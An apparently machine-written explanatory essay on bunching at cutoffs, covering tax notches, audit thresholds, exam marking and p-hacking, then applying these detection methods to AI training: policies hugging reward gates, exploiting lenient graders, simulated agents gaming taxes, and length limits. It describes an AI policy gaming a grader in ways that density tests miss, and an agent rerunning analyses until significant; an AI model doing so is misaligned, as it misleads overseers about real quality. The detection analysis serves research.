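Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million, and its threshold for research spending is 3 per cent of sales, or 9 million. It spends 7 million on research. Reporting another 2 million would cut its tax bill by about 3 million a year. The firm could spend another 2 million on research, or it could relabel 2 million of travel and office costs as research. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses alongside such costs, so relabelling is easy and auditors may struggle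 to spot it.

The tax records cover about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011, and about 8 per cent of the entries show any research spending. In those years the threshold depended on a firm's sales, and firms in each size group bunched only at their own threshold. In 2006 and 2007, when the threshold was 5 per cent for all firms, they bunched only there. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, showed no clear bunching until the reform ended those rates, and then they bunched at 3 per cent. It is hard to explain all of this without the tax cut.

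| Annual sales | Research threshold | Average rise in reported research, 2011 | Firms below the threshold that did not respond, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% of sales | 10% | 80% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% of sales | 17% | 57% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% of sales | 25% | 50% | 0.8% of sales |

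Chen and colleagues used Kleven and Waseem's method to estimate the third and fourth columns, which cover firms whose research spending was in the range the notch affected. The estimated rise for medium-sized firms is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. Many firms did not respond, because to qualify a firm must also employ enough graduates, earn most of its revenue from high-tech products and pass a special audit.

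The evidence of relabelling is the drop in other administrative spending, shown in the last column. Firms that only did more research would have no obvious reason to cut this spending exactly at the threshold. For large firms, the drop equals about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested each group at the other groups' thresholds. They also looked for firms that understated their sales to raise the ratio of research to sales, or overstated them to qualify for a lower threshold, and found neither.

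The drop isn't an exact measure of relabelling, because the firms that choose to qualify may differ from the rest, and some may have started to count research that they had previously filed as general administration. To estimate the amounts, Chen and colleagues built a model in which firms can invest, relabel or do both, and fitted it to the large firms, which do more than 80 per cent of the research. In the model, overstating research slightly costs a firm little, but the cost rises steeply as the overstated share grows.

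They estimate that relabelling makes up 24.2 per cent of reported research on average. The share rises from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent for one at the ninetieth. Real research also rose, by 16.4 per cent at the median firm that responded to the programme.

About three quarters of the reported research was therefore real, but the real share of the increase can be much smaller. Consider a firm that reports 9 million yuan of research and has both the average relabelled share and the median real increase. About 2.2 million of that is relabelled and 6.8 million is real, compared with about 5.9 million of real research without the programme. The firm's reported research has risen by about 3.1 million, and roughly 70 per cent of that rise is relabelling.

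Chen and colleagues don't conclude that China should abandon the threshold, because in their model a notch can be cheaper than a tax credit for the same amount of real research when relabelling is a serious problem. A threshold lets auditors concentrate on the firms that apply. A credit for every yuan of research would give every firm with research to claim a reason to relabel, and auditors would have to spread their attention across all of them.

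### Spanish firms below the inspection threshold

Some cutoffs change how closely the authorities scrutinize firms rather than how much tax is due. A special unit of Spain's tax authority, with more auditors per taxpayer than the rest, monitors firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Tax rates are the same on both sides of the cutoff. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found in *Under the Radar* (2018) that firms bunch just below it.

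In a 2015 version of the paper, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez describe accounts from 1995 to 2007 that cover more than 80 per cent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They estimate that firms reported €94,000 less revenue on average, including firms that did not respond because of frictions. Firms that bunched reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less than they otherwise would have, or 4.6 to 8.7 per cent of their revenue.

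A firm can keep its revenue below €6 million by turning away customers or by hiding sales. To tell which firms were doing, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at firms' reported spending on materials and wages. In their model, firms that hold back production to stay under the cutoff are more productive than other firms with similar revenue, so they use less of both inputs for each euro of revenue. If firms stayed under the cutoff only by holding back production, materials and wages would both be a larger share of revenue just above the cutoff than just below it.

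Wages fit this prediction, but materials don't, because their share of revenue drops sharply above the cutoff. Firms just below it report unusually high material costs and unusually low wages, as we would expect if they overstate purchases to save corporate and value-added tax and understate wages to save payroll tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez say the comparison doesn't isolate a causal effect but does rule out a purely real response.

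The misreporting also seems to extend well beyond the firms bunched just below the cutoff. Reported taxable profits average about 5 per cent under ordinary monitoring and 6 per cent under the special unit, and the gap persists far from the cutoff. A firm with revenue of €4 million has no reason to bunch at €6 million, but it may still report less profit than it would if the unit monitored it, and counting bunchers misses this.

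### When Colombian officials learned the formula

Colombia's government used household interviews to calculate a poverty score, and families on the poor side of a threshold could get health insurance and other benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how the scores changed over time. At first, local politicians seem to have used the system by timing the interviews, which increased around local elections. This brought more families into the system without creating a jump at the threshold.

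A sharp jump in the density then appeared exactly at the threshold, just as local officials received the formula for calculating scores. Families had already wanted the benefits, but officials could now work out which answers would make a household eligible. A real response would require many families to become poorer by just the right amount, which is hard to believe. An earlier version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* describes direct manipulation that lowered some households' scores.

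The jump was larger where the mayor's race was more competitive. Politicians there had more to gain from giving benefits to more voters, which suggests that officials changed the scores at least partly for political reasons. Something else could have changed when the formula came out, but it would have to explain why the jump appeared exactly at the threshold and was larger in close races.

### When New York teachers marked their own schools' exams

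High school students in New York have to pass the Regents exams to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65, and until 2012 teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.6 million results from about 515,000 New York City students between 2004 and 2010.

Teachers had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the first score was between 60 and 64, and head teachers could order the same for scores between 50 and 54. Dee and colleagues used these rules to identify the range of scores that teachers might have raised, so they didn't have to guess it from the histogram. They estimate that teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6 per cent of all exams.

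In maths and science, almost all the surplus scores were exactly 55 or 65. If second markings had only corrected honest mistakes, the surplus would not have stopped so neatly at the pass mark. City students in younger grades also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores showed no jump at the cutoffs.

The best evidence comes from two reforms that followed 2011 newspaper reports about the scores. The state first banned marking exams a second time. Some schools then joined a 2012 pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central locations. The table gives the share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised to a pass.

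| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on second markings | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

In 2013 every school used central marking, and the manipulation disappeared. Dee and colleagues can't tell whether central marking alone would have been enough, because every school that used it was already under the ban on second markings.

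The extra points changed only the record of what students knew, but they had real consequences. Dee and colleagues measured these by comparing students who scored in the range that teachers had manipulated with students who scored higher, before and after the reforms. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 percentage points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma.

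The second effect probably arises because students who fail have to go back and learn the material. After the reforms, the share of students in the affected range who passed at the first attempt fell by about 27 percentage points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11 points. More of them also later scored 75 or higher. The teachers' generosity therefore seems to have helped students who might otherwise have dropped out, but held back others who would have retaken the exam and learned more.

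### A hospital target that helped patients

Bunching at a cutoff doesn't by itself show that anyone cheated. From 2004, hospitals in England had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95 per cent. Managers risked losing their jobs if their hospital did badly, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

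The King's Fund, a British health think tank, describes a spike in admissions as patients' waits approached the four-hour target. Admitting a patient met the target whether or not the patient needed a hospital bed, and the think tank suggests that staff could have avoided some of these admissions with more time.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used bunching methods to estimate the target's effect on patients. The target shortened affected patients' emergency department stays by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14 per cent.

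The reason fewer patients died is less clear. A column about the study on VoxEU, an economics website, compares groups of patients. Deaths fell more in groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the shorter waits saved lives. Some of the last-minute admissions may therefore have been unnecessary, even though the target helped patients overall.

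According to the King's Fund, NHS England hoped that switching to a target for the average wait would remove the rush just before the four-hour limit. Under an average target, a minute saved counts the same whether the patient has waited one hour or nearly four. Staff would therefore have no special reason to move individual cases just inside a cutoff, and a limit on an AI policy's average cost works the same way.

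### What makes bunching more likely

People can aim for a cutoff only if they know where it is and how to reach it. In surveys of low-income American families, most of those eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit know it exists, but far fewer know how it changes with their earnings. In New York, students couldn't aim for a score of exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. The bunching at 65 was therefore evidence that teachers had caused it, even before anyone knew how. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this knowledge, because training makes passing answers more probable even if the model has no information about the cutoff.

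Bunching is narrower and often larger when people can adjust a score in smaller steps. On the New York English exam, one extra point for an essay usually added four points to the final score. A teacher could turn a 61 into a 65 or a 64 into a 68 with one essay point, but a 60 needed two. The surplus was therefore spread over several scores from the pass mark of 65 upward, and teachers seem to have left most scores of 60 unchanged. The history exams also had questions that added a single point to the final score. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school, reports that students were 5 times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history. On a chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions, where a teacher would have had to change a student's answers, the jumps were smaller but still visible.

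Higher stakes usually increase bunching, as the Danish kinks and the Colombian elections suggest. In Spain, bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales between businesses leave records that extra auditors can check, so manufacturers and wholesalers have more to lose from close monitoring. Higher stakes can also change the mix of real and relabelled responses. In Chen and colleagues' model, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent, with the threshold at 6 per cent of sales, raises the relabelled share of research by almost 10 percentage points.

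The New York teachers don't fit this pattern, at least for stakes that fall on the teachers themselves. Before the government began judging schools by exam results, they raised 60 per cent of scores just below a cutoff, compared with 42 per cent afterwards. In an experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included pass rates, teachers raised about 41 per cent of these scores, compared with 44 per cent in schools without the offer. Teachers also raised scores on optional exams that students didn't need for a basic diploma.

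Dee and colleagues think the teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The practice varied a lot between schools, and even between subjects in the same school, and it persisted more where the same teachers stayed. This suggests that local habits mattered more than official incentives, so someone looking only at the teachers' own rewards would have had little reason to expect scores to bunch at the cutoff.

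Bunching is easier when the person who gains can influence the score, or when the scorer sympathises with them. New York's students couldn't directly control their marks, but teachers at their own schools could, and the manipulation stopped when strangers took over the marking. China's value-added tax leaves invoices with a firm's trading partners, which makes it harder for the firm to invent research purchases or hide sales. Firms instead relabelled costs within a category where they decided how to classify each cost.

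## When do these methods miss gaming or raise a false alarm?

The New York teachers caused clear bunching at 65 because they could raise a mark by a few points and had no reason to raise it further. Other ways of getting past a cutoff cause no bunching, and bunching can also occur without gaming. Published research shows both problems, because researchers face a well-known cutoff and have many ways to get past it.

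### The cutoff at 1.96

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. The 0.05 threshold is equivalent to the z-score of 1.96 in the caliper test.

Significant results are often easier to publish. This tempts researchers into p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. They might drop some observations, add a control variable or collect more data. Publication bias has a similar effect without p-hacking, because insignificant results go unpublished.

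In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) looked for a surplus of results just above 1.96 in more than 21,000 tests from 684 articles, published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018. They sorted the articles by research method, including regression discontinuity, randomised trials, difference-in-differences and instrumental variables. Randomised trials assign a treatment by chance. Difference-in-differences studies compare how outcomes changed for people affected by a policy and people who weren't. Instrumental-variable studies use something outside people's control that pushed some of them towards a treatment, such as living near a college.

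Among results with z-scores between 1.76 and 2.16, difference-in-differences studies had 25 per cent more significant results than insignificant ones. The surplus was 18 per cent for instrumental variables and 3 per cent for regression discontinuity, while randomised trials had slightly fewer significant than insignificant results. In narrow enough windows, all four methods showed a jump at 1.96, the 5 per cent significance threshold, but no meaningful jump at the stricter 1 per cent threshold, where researchers have less to gain.

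Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how many results were missing below the cutoff. They fitted a curve to z-scores above 5, where researchers have little reason to p-hack, and extended it downwards. About 16 per cent of insignificant results were missing in studies using instrumental variables, compared with 1.5 per cent in randomised trials.

"Methods Matter" concluded that p-hacking and publication bias are worst in instrumental-variable studies, followed by difference-in-differences studies. Earlier drafts of the same articles had similar distributions of test statistics, so journal reviewers don't seem to have caused the pattern. The instrumental-variable studies also had a surplus of values just above 10, the usual cutoff, in the statistic economists use to check that an instrument is strong enough. This second surplus makes p-hacking a more likely explanation.

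### Small steps and unrelated tries

Simonsohn (2020), in *p-hacking fast and slow*, accepts that the uneven counts show selective reporting, but objects to inferring that a bigger jump means more p-hacking.

Suppose a researcher analyses 25,000 observations and gets a p-value of 0.09. Dropping 57 observations will change the p-value only slightly. A researcher who keeps making small changes like this until the p-value falls below 0.05 will end up just below it, because the last change is as small as the others. Simonsohn calls this slow p-hacking.

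In fast p-hacking, a researcher switches between largely unrelated analyses. In one example, an experiment tests 14 ways of nudging people to vacuum their couches more often, and the researcher compares them in pairs. One pair might give a p-value of 0.72 and another 0.001. If none of the nudges works, the p-values of two unrelated comparisons differ by 0.33 on average, so a significant p-value is not especially likely to be close to 0.05.

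Simonsohn simulated slow and fast p-hacking. Successive p-values had a correlation of 0.75 in the slow version and zero in the fast one. Both versions raised the rate of false positives from 5 to about 30 per cent, but results bunched just below 0.05 only in the slow version. A test for bunching would therefore have detected only the slow p-hacking.

He suspects that slow p-hacking is more common in observational studies and fast p-hacking in experiments, though he says nobody has measured this. If he is right, randomised trials may show few signs of p-hacking partly because of how researchers p-hack them.

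Brodeur and colleagues replied that trials leave less room for fast p-hacking. They usually involve many collaborators, a plan registered in advance and reports to funders, and they cost too much to run and then discard. Simonsohn thought these were good arguments, but he looked up one well-known researcher's registered plan and found eight "primary" outcomes, ranging from income to health, each measurable in several ways.

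They also asked how his argument could explain the gap between instrumental variables and regression discontinuity, since neither is an experiment. He suggested that choices in regression-discontinuity work, such as the shape of the fitted curve, can change the result a lot. Articles that use regression discontinuity may also report more checks that should find no effect. One article on elections and violence in Mexico listed eight such results for the period before the election.

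The jumps are still good evidence of selection. But ranking the four methods by the size of their jumps requires knowing how researchers using each method search, and neither side has data on that.

### Missing results that never existed

Simonsohn's second objection is about the estimate of missing results. Suppose half the tests in a literature look for effects that don't exist, and the other half look for effects that do. The z-scores form a bell curve around 0 in the first half and around 4 in the second. A histogram of all the z-scores then has two humps, with a dip at 2.

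A single bell curve with the same average and spread as the whole literature would peak at 2 and predict more than three times as many results there as there really are. The shortfall makes it look as if somebody hid results that in fact never existed.

Brodeur and colleagues fitted curves that were more flexible than a bell curve but still had only one hump. Simonsohn shows that a mixture of null and real effects can produce a histogram much like theirs without any selection. The share of null effects may also differ between research methods, so comparing the methods by their missing results could mislead.

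This objection doesn't affect the jump at 1.96, because a mixture of smooth distributions is itself smooth. The same distinction applies to a model's scores. If half the prompts are easy for a model and half are hard, its scores may have two humps with a dip between them. A bunching estimate that fits a single hump could show missing mass below a reward gate that falls in the dip. A density test at the gate would avoid this false alarm if its bandwidth were narrow enough.

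### Which selection rules leave a trace

Whether fast p-hacking leaves a jump depends on what researchers report when none of their analyses is significant. Suppose a treatment has no effect and a researcher can run up to seven unrelated analyses of it. The chance that at least one is significant is 30 per cent, the same as in Simonsohn's simulation. The table shows how three reporting rules affect the density of p-values at 0.05.

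| What the researcher reports | Density just past the cutoff, relative to just short of it |
|---|---|
| The first significant result, or the last one if all seven fail | 8.2 |
| The first significant result, or the best one if all seven fail | 1.2 |
| The best of all seven, whatever it is | 1.0 |

The first rule produces a huge jump but no pile, because the significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The second produces a jump that would be hard to detect in a small sample. The third produces no jump, even though the rate of false positives is the same for all three.

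In *When is p-hacking detectable?*, Faridani (2026) works out in general which reporting rules leave a trace. A z-score is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus noise that follows a bell curve. The noise blurs any sharp edge in the distribution of true effects, so honest reporting always produces a smooth histogram. A rule that treats results differently on either side of a cutoff creates a jump that no set of true effects could explain. For example, a researcher might report the first result if it is significant, and otherwise run a second analysis and report the larger of the two. This rule is always detectable with enough data.

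A researcher who always runs two analyses and reports the larger z-score can be impossible to detect. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each reported z-score is then one draw from that curve (the effect) plus the larger of two other draws from the same curve (the noise). The sum has the same distribution in an honest literature where the effects are distributed like the larger of two draws and the noise is a single draw. The p-hacked literature therefore produces the same histogram as an honest one with larger effects on average.

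Faridani gives two further examples that no test of the histogram could detect, whatever the true effects are:

- Researchers report their estimates honestly but choose the smallest of several possible standard errors. If the chosen one is half the correct one, two-sided tests of effects that don't exist come out significant 33 per cent of the time instead of 5.
- An editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance that the true effect is positive, given the result. If true effects follow a bell curve around zero, a third of the published results have negative true effects, but the histogram is what one would see if all of them were positive.

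Selection can be detectable even when the histogram is smooth. If researchers report the largest of eight independent z-scores and no effect is real, the reported z-scores have a variance of 0.37, whereas honestly reported ones must have a variance of at least 1. Faridani's own test uses clues like this by measuring how far the observed histogram is from the closest one that honest reporting could have produced. He applied it to 19,155 of the economics results and found distortions in results from all four research methods, including randomised trials. He found none in 17,680 tests from large medical trials.

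That second finding is only weak evidence of honesty. Some rules leave no trace, and Faridani shows that when true effects vary over a range, no valid test can reliably detect a share of p-hackers on the order of one over the square root of the sample size. For 10,000 results, that share is on the order of 1 per cent.

### When nobody is near the cutoff

A density test also needs observations near the cutoff. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, re-examined 291 estimates of how much schoolchildren fell behind during the pandemic. The median estimate came from a sample of 50,000 students and had an absolute z-score of 11. Only three estimates were within 0.10 of the cutoff for a significant loss, and two of those were on the insignificant side.

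With samples this large, even a modest effect is far past the significance threshold, so researchers had no need to push it over. They could still have chosen among significant results, which a test at the threshold would not detect. Some methods that compare the size of estimates with their precision did find signs of selective reporting, but the correction was small. In Luskova and colleagues' preferred estimates, the loss is about 0.12 standard deviations, or 30 per cent of a school year, compared with 0.14 before correction.

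### What a policy would leave behind

An AI policy can also reach a reward threshold through small revisions or unrelated attempts. Suppose a system receives a grader's score for each draft and needs 0.70 to pass. It revises a failing draft until it passes, and each revision adds at most 0.03. The revised drafts that pass therefore all score between 0.70 and 0.73, a clear case of threshold hugging.

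The second system writes up to five unrelated drafts, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and submits the first that passes. Its passing scores are spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00, so only a tenth of them fall in the range where the first system's are concentrated. If it submits its last draft when all five fail, the density just above the gate is about 11.5 times the density just below. If it always submits the best of the five, the density does not jump at the gate, even though 83 per cent of its submissions pass, compared with 30 per cent if it wrote only one draft.

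An AI research agent that reruns an analysis until the result is significant could search in either way, and it would face the original cutoff of 1.96.

Ideal training at a pure gate leaves a jump but no pile, as the second system does when it submits its first passing draft. A policy that learns to revise within a single long answer, checking its work against the grader's criteria as it goes, could behave more like the first system. A pile just past the gate would therefore be evidence of small adjustments, as long as nothing else penalised higher scores. If there were no pile, we could infer little about whether the policy was gaming the grader.

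A policy might also learn a trick that raises all its scores, such as a confident tone that the grader overrates, much as choosing a small standard error raises a z-score. The whole distribution shifts upwards and stays smooth, so a density test finds nothing at the gate. Faridani can rule out distributions of z-scores that are too narrow to come from honest reporting, because he knows how much noise they must contain. No such rule exists for a grader's scores, and almost any smooth histogram could come from a policy that isn't gaming the grader. Comparing the histogram with the reference policy's would reveal the shift, but only a separate assessment of the answers would show whether they had improved.

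### Round numbers

False alarms often come from heaping, which is commonly caused by rounding. If an article reports an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the z-score appears to be exactly 2, just past the cutoff, but the unrounded figures could give anything from 1 to 5. Many articles report small round figures like these, so z-scores pile up at 2 even if nobody p-hacks.

The economists Kranz and Pütz corrected the data in *Methods Matter* for rounding. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) report that all their results held after the correction except the one they call their "shakiest finding", which was about bunching. Faridani notes that conclusions in this field often depend on how researchers undo the rounding. When he added random noise to the published figures to undo it, seven earlier tests no longer detected p-hacking in the economics results, but his own test still did because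 it relies less on narrow bumps.

Round numbers can also change what people do. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017) studied millions of marathon finishing times and found that they bunch just under round times such as four hours. The runners really do finish faster, so careless recording doesn't explain the heaping. But most of them gain nothing official by finishing in 3:59 instead of 4:01. An economist who assumed that a payoff jumped at four hours would be measuring a response to an incentive that doesn't exist.

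Developers also tend to put reward gates at round numbers. A grader that marks out of 100 may give 70 more often than 69 or 71, and if there is a gate at 70, the surplus would look like a response to it. As with round incomes, similar surpluses at 60 and 80, where there is no gate, would suggest that the grader is rounding its scores.

### Scores with few possible values

The share of tests that a program passes can take only a few values. The gaps between those values may cause a false alarm in a density test designed for continuous scores, so Frandsen's test, which is designed for discrete scores, is safer.

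Pooling scores from rubrics of different lengths can cause a less obvious false alarm. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics with 6 to 11 yes-or-no criteria. Suppose all the criteria counted equally, each rubric length were equally common, and an answer had an even chance of meeting each criterion. Only rubrics with 6, 8 or 10 criteria can give a score of exactly 0.5. About 18 per cent of the pooled scores would then fall between 0.50 and 0.55, compared with about 4 per cent from 0.45 to just below 0.50. If the pass mark were 0.5, this would look like strong evidence of threshold hugging, even in a model that had never been trained with a gate.

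The real rubrics gave some criteria more weight than others, which spreads the scores out. Some of the graders Xie and colleagues tested also gave a probability that each criterion was met, rather than a yes or no, so their scores could take almost any value.

### Graders that give almost everything top marks

AI graders often give a large share of answers the highest possible mark, which researchers call score saturation. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured it on seven sets of translations, using two large language models as graders. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most saturated set.

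| Grader | Top marks when judging translations one at a time | Top marks when judging several together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28% to 64% | 22% to 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19% to 47% | 3% to 13% |

Judging translations together helped because the grader could detect small differences between them. The problem can also get worse during training. When Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with a grader that judged one answer at a time, the rewards rose quickly to near the maximum and then levelled off.

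Xie and colleagues trained copies of the same model with different graders, then looked at eight groups of four answers from late in each run. One grader, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, scored all 32 answers above 0.95, but GPT-4o, used as an outside grader, gave the resulting policy an average of only 0.506. A smaller grader scored all four answers above 0.95 in just one of the eight groups, and the policy trained with it got 0.643 from GPT-4o. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 0.95 and 0.506 suggests that the larger grader's near-perfect scores came mostly from leniency.

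The effect on a test for threshold hugging depends on where the gate is. If it were at 0.95, all the larger grader's scores would be crowded just above it. That would look like hugging, but it would happen because scores can't go above 1. If the gate were at 0.70, none of those scores would be near it, so a density test would find no jump even if the policy had learned to exploit the grader's leniency on every answer.

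## What have AI systems done when they faced a cutoff?

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated a small economy in which software agents earn money, pay income tax and learn to make themselves better off through reinforcement learning. More recent studies have given language models a length limit for their answers, or asked them to analyse data in fields where a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05.

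### Taxpayers that learn

In the simulated economy, four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with the work it has done, so it faces much the same trade-off as the taxpayers in Saez's model. Each run lasts ten tax years, and at the end of each year the government divides the tax revenue equally among the agents.

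Zheng and colleagues compared several tax systems, including a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, where marginal rates rise with income. In another system, a second trained policy acted as the government and chose a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate applied only to income within its bracket, so the agents faced kinks but no notches.

High-earning agents learned to vary their income from year to year, which put more of it into brackets with low rates. Zheng and colleagues, who call this tax gaming, found that these agents paid less tax than they would have on the same average income earned evenly over the ten years. Tax gaming differs from evasion because the agents change when they earn income and can't hide it from the government. The agents did not vary their income this way under the US schedule.

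The tax an agent pays can depend on how it spreads its income across years. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays only 60. If the two rates swap places, as in a progressive tax, the steady earner pays 20 and the uneven earner pays 60. The trained government's schedule also had a stretch where rates fell as income rose, with its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower ones between 160 and 510.

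This response to tax brackets pushes an agent's incomes apart, so it isn't bunching. The standard model predicts a gap in incomes around 160 coins, where the marginal rate falls. An agent willing to earn its 160th coin at the higher rate has even more reason to earn the 161st at the lower one.

The income data are also too coarse to show whether incomes bunched at other cutoffs. Zheng and colleagues counted how many of 16,000 incomes fell into each bracket under each tax system. Under the trained government, at least 64 per cent more incomes were between 204 and 510 coins than under the other systems, and 92 per cent fewer were above 510. Some incomes in the 204–510 bracket may have been just below 510, but the count can't show this because the bracket is 306 coins wide. Although agents could see their current marginal rate, any bunching would probably have been spread out, because a skilled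 builder's income rises in steps of up to 30 coins and the training method encourages agents to keep some randomness in their actions.

The simulation also shows that one taxpayer's response can change another's income, which the simple bunching model rules out. When the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. The two least skilled agents then earned less from selling materials, even though their incomes were below that bracket. A conventional regression on the simulated tax data gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but Saez's formula for setting tax rates, which takes the elasticity as an input, gave the best results with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to these interactions.

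### A limit of 4,000 tokens

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and longer working takes more time and money. Some developers therefore build a length limit into the reward, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

A length limit resembles a tax notch more closely than a pass mark does. Both favour staying below the cutoff, and the model's answers often start out far above it, as did the incomes of taxpayers who bunch. Longer reasoning also tends to help with hard questions, so the policy can gain by staying near the limit, much as a taxpayer gains by earning as much as possible without crossing the notch.

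Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B with a simple length limit. A correct answer earned a reward if it was no longer than 4,000 tokens and zero if it was longer. Before training, the model's answers to questions from a hard American mathematics competition averaged 13,241 tokens. After training, its answers to the same questions averaged 3,230 tokens, and slightly more of them were correct.

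The average answer length first dropped quickly and then rose slowly. Liu, Dong and colleagues interpret the second phase as the model learning to use its full allowance. In an earlier version of the training, the average had levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The later version replaced any question on which all 16 sampled answers earned the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half the questions earned zero on every try, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, close to 40 per cent earned the full reward on every try, usually with short answers. Such questions contribute little or nothing to learning, so replacing them probably meant that the model trained on more questions where a longer answer affected the reward.

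Part of the increase may come from the changing mix of questions. As the model improves, easy questions drop out of the training batches and harder ones with longer answers take their place. If the reported averages cover only the questions that remain, they could rise even if the model's answers to each question stayed the same length.

These results are only averages, so they don't show whether many answers fell just under the limit. An average of 3,230 tokens could come from half the answers having 3,900 tokens, just under the limit, and half having 2,560. It could also come from nine in ten answers having 2,500 tokens and the tenth having 9,800, with none near the limit.

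The lengths recorded during training would be misleading too. Training stops each answer at 4,000 tokens, so a histogram would have a spike at exactly 4,000 even if the model had learned nothing about the limit. The answers in that spike would be unfinished and would have earned no reward. To see whether lengths bunch below the limit, a researcher has to let answers run past it, as Liu, Dong and colleagues did when they tested the trained model and allowed it 32,000 tokens.

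The researchers also tried a limit that depended on the question. For questions the model already answered correctly at least half the time, they cut the limit to 2,000 tokens and trained for another 150 steps. The average length across five tests fell from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens, a much smaller drop than the cut in the limit, with little change in accuracy. Many of the model's answers to easy questions were probably below 2,000 tokens already.

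### A budget for the average

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget for the average length of a model's answers. Hard questions can then have long answers as long as easy ones have short answers. For an answer of L tokens and a budget of B, the reward is

r − λ × max((L − B)/B, 0)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The multiplier λ adjusts during training to keep the average near the budget. With a budget of 2,000 and a λ of 0.3, a correct answer earns 1 if it has up to 2,000 tokens and 0.85 if it has 3,000. If the average stays within the budget for long enough, λ falls to zero and the length of an answer no longer affects its reward.

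Although the target is an average, each answer therefore faces a kink at the budget. The designers first tried a penalty that also rewarded answers for being shorter than the budget, as the standard Lagrange method does, but early in training the model collapsed into extremely short, often useless answers. The kink removes the incentive to shorten answers that are already within the budget.

Ideal training with a KL penalty only changes how common each answer is, so a kink in the reward should not produce the spike that a kink in a tax does. With a β of 0.1, a λ of 0.3 and a budget of 2,000 tokens, correct answers within the budget would keep their relative frequencies. Relative to those, the frequency of correct answers would be multiplied by 0.22 at 3,000 tokens and by 0.05 at 4,000. The density would bend at the budget and then fall away without a jump.

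Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of DeepScaleR-1.5B with four different budgets. In training, the average length soon fell below each budget and then stayed close to it, as we would expect from Fan and colleagues' theorem on average limits. Since the copies differed only in their budgets, this is good evidence that the budget determined the average. The table shows how the trained models did on four sets of mathematics questions, of which MATH had the shortest answers and AIME the longest.

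| Budget | Average tokens, all four tests | Average tokens, MATH | Average tokens, AIME | Correct answers, all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 1,049 | 2,665 | 47.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 1,353 | 3,458 | 48.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 1,516 | 3,803 | 49.1% |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 | 50.3% |

The average answer length on the tests rises with the budget but exceeds it in every row. The tests used a different mix of questions than training did. They also allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 in training, so a few very long answers could raise the average a lot.

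The main results are again averages, but comparing tests gives a little information about individual answers. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model averaged 1,556 on a typical set of MATH questions and 3,976 on AIME, so its answers can't all have been close to 2,000. Answer length seems to rise with the difficulty of the question, as the designers intended when they limited the average.

### A penalty on the longest answers

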